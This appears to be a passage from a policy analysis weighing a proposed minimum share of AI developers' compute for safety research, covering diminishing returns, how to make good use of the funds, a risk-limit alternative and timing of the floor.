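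Even genuine safety research can improve capabilities. Under the proposal, 25% of compute goes to safety research and 5% to capability research. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, which would double the effective amount of capability research. Gan finds that a regulator choosing a constant rule would gain more from knowing whether safety research has this side effect than from knowing whether it is unusually weak.

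A publication rule also fits research much better than infrastructure. A developer can't publish the layout of its secure data centre or the exact signals its monitors detect without helping attackers. A floor that counts only published work would do little for weight security, which would need a separate requirement.

### Diminishing returns

Developers would probably fund the best safety projects first, so each further increase in safety compute should achieve less. In Gan's formula, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by 21%, and raising the share fivefold to 25% speeds up learning by 62%.

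These gains could still be worth the cost, because in the model each bit of knowledge reduces all future danger. A 36% increase in learning cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. That result assumes the 5% a developer already spends is fairly productive. If safety researchers don't know which experiments to run, giving them more chips will help much less.

This problem would be smaller if the floor were measured in dollars rather than research compute, because a company could pay for guards, human reviewers or better test environments when further experiments were no longer useful. But a broader definition would also make it easier to relabel other spending as safety spending.

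### Making good use of the money

A safety team that suddenly received five times as many chips might not have enough people or ideas to use them. It might run large, uninformative experiments just to meet the target. A company could also give the team its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team, so a floor would have to specify computing power, not just the number of chips.

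AI Futures Project would raise the floor from 5% towards 25% only once the research seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Companies could also donate compute to outside non-profits. This would help researchers who have ideas but can't afford to test them on large models, and companies could less easily use a shortage of their own staff as an excuse.

A gradual increase conflicts with Gan's finding that safety research should come early. The conflict is smaller if companies start before AI can fully automate coding, which is where his model begins, and AI Futures Project does want trials now. But AI Futures Project also thinks time is more valuable late in the process, because more capable AI could then help with safety research, whereas Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. It could be better for safety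 spending to come later relative to customer use only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the period.

Regulators could instead limit the danger and let companies decide how to spend their money. AI Futures Project prefers this in principle and gives an illustrative limit of a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover, averaged across three companies. Any safeguard that worked would help a developer comply, including monitoring and safer model design. But independent assessors would have to estimate the danger, and companies would press them for low estimates. Compute shares are a cruder measure but much easier to check.

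IFP would wait until automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, then encourage companies to move staff and compute to safety work or serving customers. This avoids an unnecessary expense if the threshold is never reached, but a company that waited could have spare chips and nobody trained to use them for safety. Testing a small floor beforehand, as AI Futures Project recommends, would give a company time to hire people and learn which projects are worth expanding.
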